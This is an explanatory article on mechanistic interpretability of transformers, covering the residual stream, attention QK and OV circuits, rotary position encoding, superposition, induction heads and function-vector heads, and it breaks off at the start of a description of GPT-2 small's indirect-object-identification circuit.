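# How Attention Heads and the Residual Stream Carry Information in Large Language Models

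## How a transformer stores and moves information

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every large language model. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. It keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for every piece of the input, and a stack of layers, applied in order, updates those vectors. Most of the computation in a layer treats each position in the text separately, but attention carries information from one position to another. Without attention, a model could not reliably continue "The man I saw yesterday" with "is" rather than "are", because the verb must agree with "man", which comes three words before the last one.

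Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute, has a small set of terms for how information moves through a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out most of them. It rewrites the standard equations in an equivalent form that would run very slowly on a computer but makes it much easier to see which part of a model does what.

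### From token to prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Solinsky and Pakhomov follow the example sentence through Pythia-70m, a small open model for research. The sentence becomes five tokens, numbered 510, 637, 309, 3047 and 11066. Each number identifies a row in the embedding matrix, a table with 50,304 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. The 512 numbers in that row are the token's starting vector.

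Every layer then adds something to that vector. A standard layer has two parts. The attention part draws on the vectors at the current position and earlier ones. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network) uses the vector at the current position only. The running total is the residual stream. There is one for each token position, although a few recent designs keep several. For position $i$ after $L$ layers it is simply

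$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{l}\right)$$

where $x_i^0$ is the embedding. The stream does no computing of its own. Solinsky and Pakhomov compare it to a river and the layer outputs to tributaries, and the five rivers in the example meet only inside attention.

An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by one matrix to get a vector usually about four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each number and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length: $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,g(W_{\text{in}}x)$. The numbers that come out of $g$ are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as measuring how well the stream matches one fixed pattern and adding more or less of one fixed vector depending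 on the match.

At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts them to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too:

$$\text{logits} = W_U x^{0} + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_U\,\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h} + \sum_{\text{layers}} W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}^{l}$$

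Researchers can therefore calculate how much a particular attention head contributed to the score for "is", a method called direct logit attribution. It measures only the head's direct effect on the score, so a head that matters because a later layer uses its output may appear to contribute little or nothing. The term $W_U x^0$ skips all the layers, so it can reflect only which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

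Models differ greatly in size. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that many interpretability experiments use, has 12 layers, 12 heads in each layer and a stream of 768 dimensions, according to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, 64 heads in each layer, a stream of 2,880 dimensions and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its attention layers account for less than 1% of its 117 billion parameters. Nearly all the rest are in the MLP layers. Each MLP layer has 128 alternative versions ("experts"), and four of them run for any given token.

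### What an attention head does

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head uses four learned matrices. The query, key and value matrices ($W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$) shrink a stream vector to a short vector of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, 64 in both GPT-2 small and gpt-oss. The output matrix $W_O$ expands a short vector back to the full width of the stream. To update position $i$, a head goes through four steps:

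1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the current position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. Later positions are off limits, since the model has to predict them.
2. It scores each position by the dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.
3. It applies softmax to the scores. The resulting weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one and make up the attention pattern.
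4. It takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

Textbooks usually describe the last step as joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that you get exactly the same answer if you cut this matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its block, and add the products. The heads in a layer are therefore independent, since each adds its own vector to the stream without input from the others.

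Real models differ slightly from this description. In gpt-oss, groups of eight heads share their key and value matrices. Half of its attention layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens, and an extra learned term in the softmax lets a head give almost no weight to any token.

Substituting the definitions into each other gives a more compact version:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\left(W_Q^{\top}W_K\right)x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\left(W_O W_V\right)x_j$$

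The four matrices now appear only as two products. $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is the QK circuit, and it determines which positions the head reads from. $W_OW_V$ is the OV circuit, and it determines what the head copies and how that information appears in the destination vector. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record all its attention patterns, and run it again with the patterns fixed at those values. If the model has no MLP layers and we ignore normalization, its output in the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because attention is nonlinear only in how it computes the patterns.

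A small example shows how both circuits work. Suppose the stream has four dimensions, where dimension 1 means "singular noun", dimension 2 means "a verb is due" and dimension 3 means "the verb should be singular". The source position, "man", holds $(1,0,0,0)$, and the destination, "yesterday", holds $(0,1,0,0)$. The example uses a head whose short vectors have one number each.

- The query matrix multiplies dimension 2 by three, so the destination's query is 3. The key matrix picks out dimension 1, so the key is 1 at the source and 0 at the destination.
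- The scores are therefore 3 for the source and 0 for the destination itself. Since $e^3 \approx 20.09$ and $e^0 = 1$, the attention weights are $20.09/21.09 \approx 0.953$ and $0.047$.
- The OV matrix copies dimension 1 into dimension 3. It turns the source vector into $(0,0,1,0)$ and the destination vector, which has nothing in dimension 1, into $(0,0,0,0)$.
- The head's output is $0.953 \times (0,0,1,0) + 0.047 \times (0,0,0,0) = (0,0,0.953,0)$.

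Adding this to the destination gives $(0,1,0.953,0)$. The destination keeps what it had and gains a slightly weakened copy of the noun's number in a different dimension, where the unembedding can use it to raise the score for "is". The source vector does not change. If the QK circuit instead gave both positions a score of 0, each weight would be 0.5 and the destination would become $(0,1,0.5,0)$. Changing the OV circuit would leave the weights the same but write the information in a different direction. The example omits the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ (which equals 1 here) and the normalization of vectors before the head reads them.

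Pythia-70m seems to use a similar mechanism with the roles reversed. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed "plural" features from plural subject nouns, the model switched to singular verbs, and the opposite change produced plural verbs. "Singular" features had a weaker effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. They found similar results in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

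How much information a head moves from a position depends on the value vector there as well as the attention weight. A head can put a weight of 0.9 on a position and still move very little if that value vector is close to zero.

### Subspaces, bandwidth and virtual weights

Each attention head is narrow compared with the residual stream. A head in GPT-2 small reads and writes through 64 numbers, so whatever it adds to the 768-dimensional stream always falls within the same 64-dimensional subspace. *Formulation*, a set of course notes by Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), makes the same point by noting that the OV and QK matrices are large but have low rank, and that training fixes the subspaces they span, regardless of the input.

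Two heads can write to subspaces that barely overlap, so a later layer can read one head's output without picking up the other's. Information stays in its subspace until some layer cancels it by adding its negative. A head can therefore recover information from an earlier position many layers after another component wrote it there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) relies on this property to explain how models keep track of who believes what.

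The residual stream has limited space, though. Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many neurons in the first half of a 50-layer model as the stream has dimensions, and the same number in the second half. Attention heads also write to the stream. In gpt-oss-120b, the 64 heads in each layer produce 64 numbers each, for a total of 4,096, which is more than the stream's 2,880 dimensions. Embeddings and unembeddings seem to use a fairly small share of the dimensions, at least in large models, which leaves room for the other layers. There are also hints that some components free up space. Certain neurons have output weights that point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so they would erase what they detect. It isn't clear how general this is, or whether these neurons have a more specific purpose.

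Because the stream is additive, a layer can also read directly what a much earlier layer wrote. If the earlier layer writes with the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and the later layer reads with $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ describes how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Computing them doesn't require running the model. They are also the natural way to measure composition, where a head uses the output of an earlier head in its query, key or value.

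*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the stream's linearity implies less than people often assume. If someone adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer 10, the final vector does not simply shift by $v$, because every later layer receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly. The additive form of the stream therefore cannot by itself justify steering a model by adding vectors, or reading its middle layers with the unembedding matrix, so those methods have to be judged by their results.

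This seems right, and it limits what the sums above can show. Given a completed run's normalization factors, they account for that run exactly, but they don't predict what the model would do if one of the terms changed.

### Rotation and normalization

In the idealised model, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Directions in the stream can carry meaning, but there is no reason for the coordinate axes to be among the meaningful ones, so the 17th number in a stream vector need not mean anything by itself. To see why, suppose we multiply everything that the embedding and the layers write by a rotation $R$, and replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^{\top}$. Since $(WR^{\top})(Rx) = Wx$, each layer receives exactly what it received before, and the model's predictions stay the same even though the coordinates have changed. Neurons inside an MLP layer do have a privileged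 basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

Normalization complicates the picture slightly. Before each attention or MLP layer reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to keep training stable. Layer normalization subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many recent models, including gpt-oss, use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

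$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{k} x_k^2}}$$

again with a learned scale. Everything except the division is a fixed operation that can be merged into the next matrix. The division depends on the vector itself, and it has two consequences. Layers respond to the direction of the stream and not to its overall length. And a contribution of fixed size counts for less as the rest of the stream grows.

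Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation argument on trained models. They took a model with a form of RMSNorm that treats all directions alike and applied a random rotation to all its matrices, and its loss barely changed. They also trained a model with a different random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and it learned essentially as well as an ordinary one.

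The transformer architecture doesn't favour any particular axes in the residual stream, but ordinary training leads models to favour some. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates that reached extreme values, which should almost never happen along random directions. Researchers mainly suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the size of its updates separately for each coordinate. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong post, supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter model in which the effect disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

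### Position

The attention equations so far don't depend on word order. If two earlier tokens swapped places, a first-layer head would give them the same scores as before. GPT-2 therefore adds to each token's embedding a vector for its position, so the residual stream also carries information about position.

Many newer models, including Pythia and gpt-oss, use rotary position encoding instead, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). It leaves the stream alone and acts on queries and keys. The method groups the numbers in a query or key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

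$$(R_m q)^{\top}(R_n k) = q^{\top}R_{n-m}k$$

so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where they are in the text. Take a pair that turns by 30 degrees per position, with query and key both equal to $(1,0)$ before rotation. Their dot product is 1 at distance zero, 0 at a distance of three tokens and −1 at a distance of six. Rotation never changes the length of a vector, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes.

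Each pair of dimensions rotates at its own speed. Fast pairs distinguish nearby tokens, while slow pairs change noticeably only over long distances. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the dimensions of a head respond unevenly to distance.

The QK circuit therefore has a slightly different matrix, $W_Q^{\top}R_{n-m}W_K$, for every distance. The OV circuit is unaffected, so once the attention weights are set, a head copies the same information from a position at any distance. *RoVE* (2026) describes a variant that also rotates the values, which would make the copied content depend on distance.

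### Features, superposition and geometry

The working assumption in most of this research is that models represent features, recognisable properties such as "plural noun", as directions rather than as single coordinates. A feature's strength is how far the stream vector extends along its direction, and the full vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The best-known evidence comes from older word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen".

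A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. But if small deviations from a right angle are acceptable, the number of directions grows exponentially with $n$. A model can use this to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a feature with strength 5 makes the other appear present with strength 0.5. This is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

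Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity (each feature was absent 80% of the time), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap quite a lot (a cosine of 0.31). Directions further apart overlap negatively, and the network's nonlinear function can set the resulting negative readings to zero.

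These were toy networks with artificial data, and the paper says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. But Ferrando and colleagues cite later evidence of superposition in the early layers of a language model.

Superposition also makes virtual weights harder to interpret. When feature directions overlap, the product of two layers' weights contains connections between unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) see these spurious connections as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour from its weights in general, rather than on one particular input.

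Talk of the "geometry" of the stream refers to properties that researchers can measure:

- Directions correspond to features, and the angle between two directions shows how much they interfere or how closely related they are.
- Length reflects how strongly features are present, although normalization hides the total length from the layers.
- Dimension is the number of independent ways in which a collection of vectors varies. It can be far smaller than the number of coordinates.
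- Curvature matters for quantities that take many values, such as a count. As the count goes up, the vectors may move along a straight line or along a curve that bends through several dimensions. The general term for such a curve or curved surface is a manifold.

### Basic tools

One method that recurs in this research is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of features, typically a few dozen from a dictionary of many thousands. The reconstruction is imperfect, and whether the dictionary contains the model's "real" features is partly a matter of judgement.

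A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a language model's internal vectors. An accurate probe shows that the vectors contain this information, but the language model may not use it.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses. Ablation removes a component or a direction, often by replacing it with zero or its average value, and measures what the model loses. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on a different input. In an illustration from Ferrando and colleagues, transplanting the output of one MLP layer changes the model's answer from "Italy" to "France". Results from both methods need careful interpretation, because zeros and transplanted values can put a model in a state it never reaches on normal text, and other components sometimes compensate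 for the change.

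## Induction heads in small attention-only models

Researchers can read some of a very small transformer's algorithm directly from its weights, instead of working it out through experiments as they usually do with language models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues did this for transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. Most of these models had 12 heads of 64 dimensions in each layer and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

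The two-layer models contained induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "A" again, an induction head raises the score for "B". This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to predict better without changing its weights. Researchers have since found induction heads in models with billions of parameters, but they disagree about how much of in-context learning the heads explain in these larger models.

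### Expanding a one-layer model into paths

Without any layers, a transformer could learn only bigrams, meaning which tokens tend to follow which. An attention layer adds one term for every head. Let $t_j$ stand for the token at position $j$, written as a list of 50,000 numbers that are all zero except for a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. If we ignore normalization, the logits at position $i$ are

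$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\left(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\right) t_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The term without a head is the bigram term. Each head term involves three tokens: the source token the head reads from, the current token, and a possible next token whose score the head changes. Elhage and colleagues call these triples skip-trigrams because the source token can be any distance back.

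Apart from the effect of position, two tables describe each head completely. The expanded QK circuit, $W_E^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_KW_E$, contains an attention score for every pair of current and source tokens. The expanded OV circuit, $W_UW_OW_VW_E$, shows how much each source token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token when the head attends to it. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, but the largest ones show recognisable patterns. For example, when the source token is "Israel" and the current token is "K", the head raises the score for "nes", as in "Knesset".

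Most heads use much of their capacity for copying. Attending to a token raises that token's score as the next token, and the QK circuit limits this to places where the token could plausibly come next. Some of the copying compensates for quirks of the tokenizer. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the score for "alph".

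Keeping the two tables separate also causes errors. A head's effect is roughly the product of one function of the source and current tokens and another of the source and next tokens, so the head can't represent a relationship that depends on all three. Suppose a head gives "keep" a weight of 0.9 whenever the current token is "in" or "at", and reading "keep" at full weight would add 2 to the scores for "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 1.8 to the scores for both words after either "in" or "at". This makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, as it should, but also "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the trained models but didn't measure how much they hurt the models' predictions. Other terms, such as the bigram term, can offset part of the effect.

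One-layer models are therefore understandable in the way a huge database is. Every entry has a clear meaning, but nobody can hold all of them in mind. Individual entries can also be misleading, since a head may have a near-zero weight for a pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair.

### A test for copying

Elhage and colleagues wanted a single statistic to show whether a head copies, and chose the eigenvalues of its expanded OV circuit. An eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of tokens that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the combination raise each other's scores. Plural nouns could behave like this, as could different spellings of one word. The matrix is enormous, but for a head with 64 dimensions it has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, which can be computed from a 64-by-64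 matrix.

A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with a manual inspection of the tables.

The test isn't conclusive, though. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but its top left entry is negative, so the first token lowers its own score. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own scores on average. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" treats positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, not proof.

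### Three ways for heads to combine

A head in the second layer reads a stream that already contains the output of the first layer. It can use that output in three ways:

- In query composition, the later head's query depends on what an earlier head wrote at the current position. Information that has already arrived there then affects where the later head reads.
- In key composition, the later head's keys depend on what an earlier head wrote at the source positions. A position can then receive attention because of the tokens before it and not only because of its own token.
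- In value composition, the later head copies onward what an earlier head wrote.

The weights show how strongly two heads are connected. For key composition, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert (W_Q^{\top}W_K)(W_OW_V)\rVert}{\lVert W_Q^{\top}W_K\rVert\,\lVert W_OW_V\rVert}$$

where the QK circuit belongs to the later head, the OV circuit belongs to the earlier one, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Elhage and colleagues compared the result with the value for random matrices of the same shape.

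Value composition makes a pair of heads act like one extra head, which "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls a virtual attention head. Two heads that each copy from the previous token would together copy from two tokens back. A model with two layers of 12 heads has 144 such pairs, so they could matter in total even if each had a weak effect. But removing every path through two heads, while holding the model's attention patterns fixed at their recorded values, barely changed the loss (the average penalty for giving the correct token a low probability). The important connection in this model was key composition between one first-layer head, which mostly attends to the previous token, and several second-layer heads.

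### How an induction head works

In the sequence "A B C A", the model should next predict "B". To find "B" by matching, a head would have to attend to it because "A" came before it. A head in a one-layer model cannot do this because its attention score depends only on the source token, the current token and their positions. A head in an earlier layer must first copy information about "A" to the position of "B".

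The toy model with a four-dimensional stream can do this if we give its dimensions new meanings. Dimension 1 means "this token is A", dimension 2 "this token is B", dimension 3 "the previous token was A", and dimension 4 "B comes next". The token "C" and a marker at the start of the text have zeros in all four dimensions.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer gives a weight of 0.953 to the preceding position and 0.047 to the current one. Its OV circuit copies dimension 1 into dimension 3. The vector for "B" changes from $(0,1,0,0)$ to $(0,1,0.953,0)$.
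2. An induction head in the second layer computes its query by multiplying dimension 1 by three, so the query at the final "A" is 3. Its key at each position is the number in dimension 3.
3. Softmax converts the resulting scores into attention weights.

| Token | Stream after the first layer | Score from the final "A" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 |
| A | (1, 0, 0.047, 0) | 0.14 | 0.05 |
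| B | (0, 1, 0.953, 0) | 2.86 | 0.80 |
| C | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 |
| A | (1, 0, 0.047, 0) | 0.14 | 0.05 |

4. The induction head's OV circuit copies dimension 2 into dimension 4. Only "B" has anything in dimension 2, so the final position gains 0.80 in dimension 4 and becomes $(1,0,0.047,0.80)$. The unembedding then raises the score for "B".

If we remove the previous-token head, every key is zero and all five positions get an attention weight of 0.2. The final position gains only 0.2 in dimension 4, even though the induction head's parameters haven't changed.

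The toy head works for one pair of tokens. A real induction head has to match any token with an earlier copy of itself, which means that the combined matrix

$$W_E^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)_{\text{induction}}\,(W_OW_V)_{\text{previous}}\,W_E$$

should give high scores to pairs of identical tokens. This is the same property as copying, so the eigenvalue test applies again. All the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues both in this matrix and in their OV circuits. The authors considered whether the check was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their strong key composition. But a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

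They also tested the heads on sequences of random tokens, each repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such text, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the previous copy. When there was no earlier match, they attended to the first token. The value vector there is small, so the heads moved almost no information.

The attention pattern alone would be misleading. It shows the final "A" attending to "B", but not that it does so because of the "A" before "B". A bug in the code for the 2021 analysis had hidden some of the composition in the two-layer model. The corrected figures show that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so they may match more than one preceding token. Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku explains induction through individual features instead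 of whole heads.

### A sudden change during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training to see when these heads form. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens, then stayed almost constant. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. An improvement of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5 on average.) Induction heads appeared during the same period, when the loss curve also had a visible bump. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the improvement.

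The change improved some predictions and made others worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at predicting the later parts of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. But they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before.

Timing alone can't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Nearly all the models had also trained on the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

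$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. A head can then do induction without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual.

In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no such results for its largest models. It therefore rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones. Some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model suggested a broader role. They copied random sequences, as the definition of an induction head requires, but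 one also matched words across English, French and German, and another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category in an invented classification task.

### Induction in larger models

Researchers usually identify induction heads in larger models by an induction score. They give the model $N$ random tokens and then the same sequence again, so that position $N+j$ repeats the token at position $j$. The score is the average attention that a head pays from each repeated token to the token after its first copy:

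$$S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

The score measures where a head attends, not what it copies. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues examined scored 0.85 on a similar measure of attention but only 0.20 on a measure of copying.

Induction heads matter when a task consists of repetition. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 14 letters, each list followed by an exact copy, and then had them copy a new list. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing the 50 heads with the highest induction scores lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. The results were noisy, though. In the base version of the same model, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction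 heads.

Some induction heads also handle repetition that depends on context. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences from shuffled chunks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", so "c" was sometimes followed by "a" and sometimes by "b". They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Induction heads in early layers attended to all earlier successors of a token, while some in later layers came to favour the successor from the matching type of chunk. Without any induction heads, the two smaller models predicted no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before.

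Saanum and colleagues then removed one previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick the right one. Other heads must therefore have supplied enough information for basic induction, and the removed head must have carried more than the identity of the previous token.

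Few-shot tasks are a harder case. A prompt might contain ten English words with their German translations, followed by a new English word. The correct answer usually doesn't appear anywhere in the prompt, so literal copying can't produce it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these heads, they used a method from earlier research:

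1. Average a head's output over many correct prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The mean rise over many tasks is the head's function-vector score.

The study covered 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads still typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing many induction heads is likely to remove some function-vector heads too.

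Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they kept any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads affected few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either type had similar effects.

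Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 results therefore comes from using "in-context learning" in two senses.

The control shows that these models can do without heads that specialise in induction, but it gives little evidence about heads that do both jobs. Training records from the Pythia models suggest that the two functions are closely linked. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, while the researchers saw no head change in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy also began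 to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism, but they didn't test this by blocking induction during training.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, came closer to such a test by encouraging induction. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and gave other models the same amount of computation but mixed in short sequences of 20 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The extra practice brought no consistent gain on few-shot tasks, and at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on ordinary text did best on simple tasks such as capitalising words. They then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and measured the relative change in performance on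 these simple tasks:

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With copied sequences: induction heads removed | With copied sequences: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that strong induction activity doesn't mean that a model relies on it. This is convincing for the two smaller model sizes. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained only on ordinary text had earlier and stronger peaks in induction activity, so its greater reliance on induction heads is less surprising. The 17% improvement after removing random heads from the smallest model also suggests a lot of noise. The drops of 15–23% don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz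 didn't exclude heads that also carry function vectors.

The effect of induction heads also depends on how much text comes before the token the model has to predict. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer with 36 layers, another grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers from the middle, and the last applied a block of eight layers twice. In all three models, ablation with exclusion again showed that removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more harm to the improvement between early and late tokens.

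Kapl and colleagues then removed 9% of the heads and measured the increase in loss at every position in texts of 4,096 tokens. Beyond the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing, presumably because a longer text contains more material worth copying. In the grown and looped models, induction heads came to matter more than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens, but in the ordinary transformer function-vector heads mattered more throughout. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the difference between the three.

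## How GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually predicts "Mary". An induction head alone could not do this, because the model has to leave out the repeated name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. The task has since become a standard test for interpretability methods, so later researchers have re-examined many parts of the explanation.

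Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. For each sentence they measured the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

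### Seven classes of heads

A circuit is the part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. This one detects that "John" occurs twice, then steers attention away from "John", and then copies the remaining name. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
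| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write where it is |
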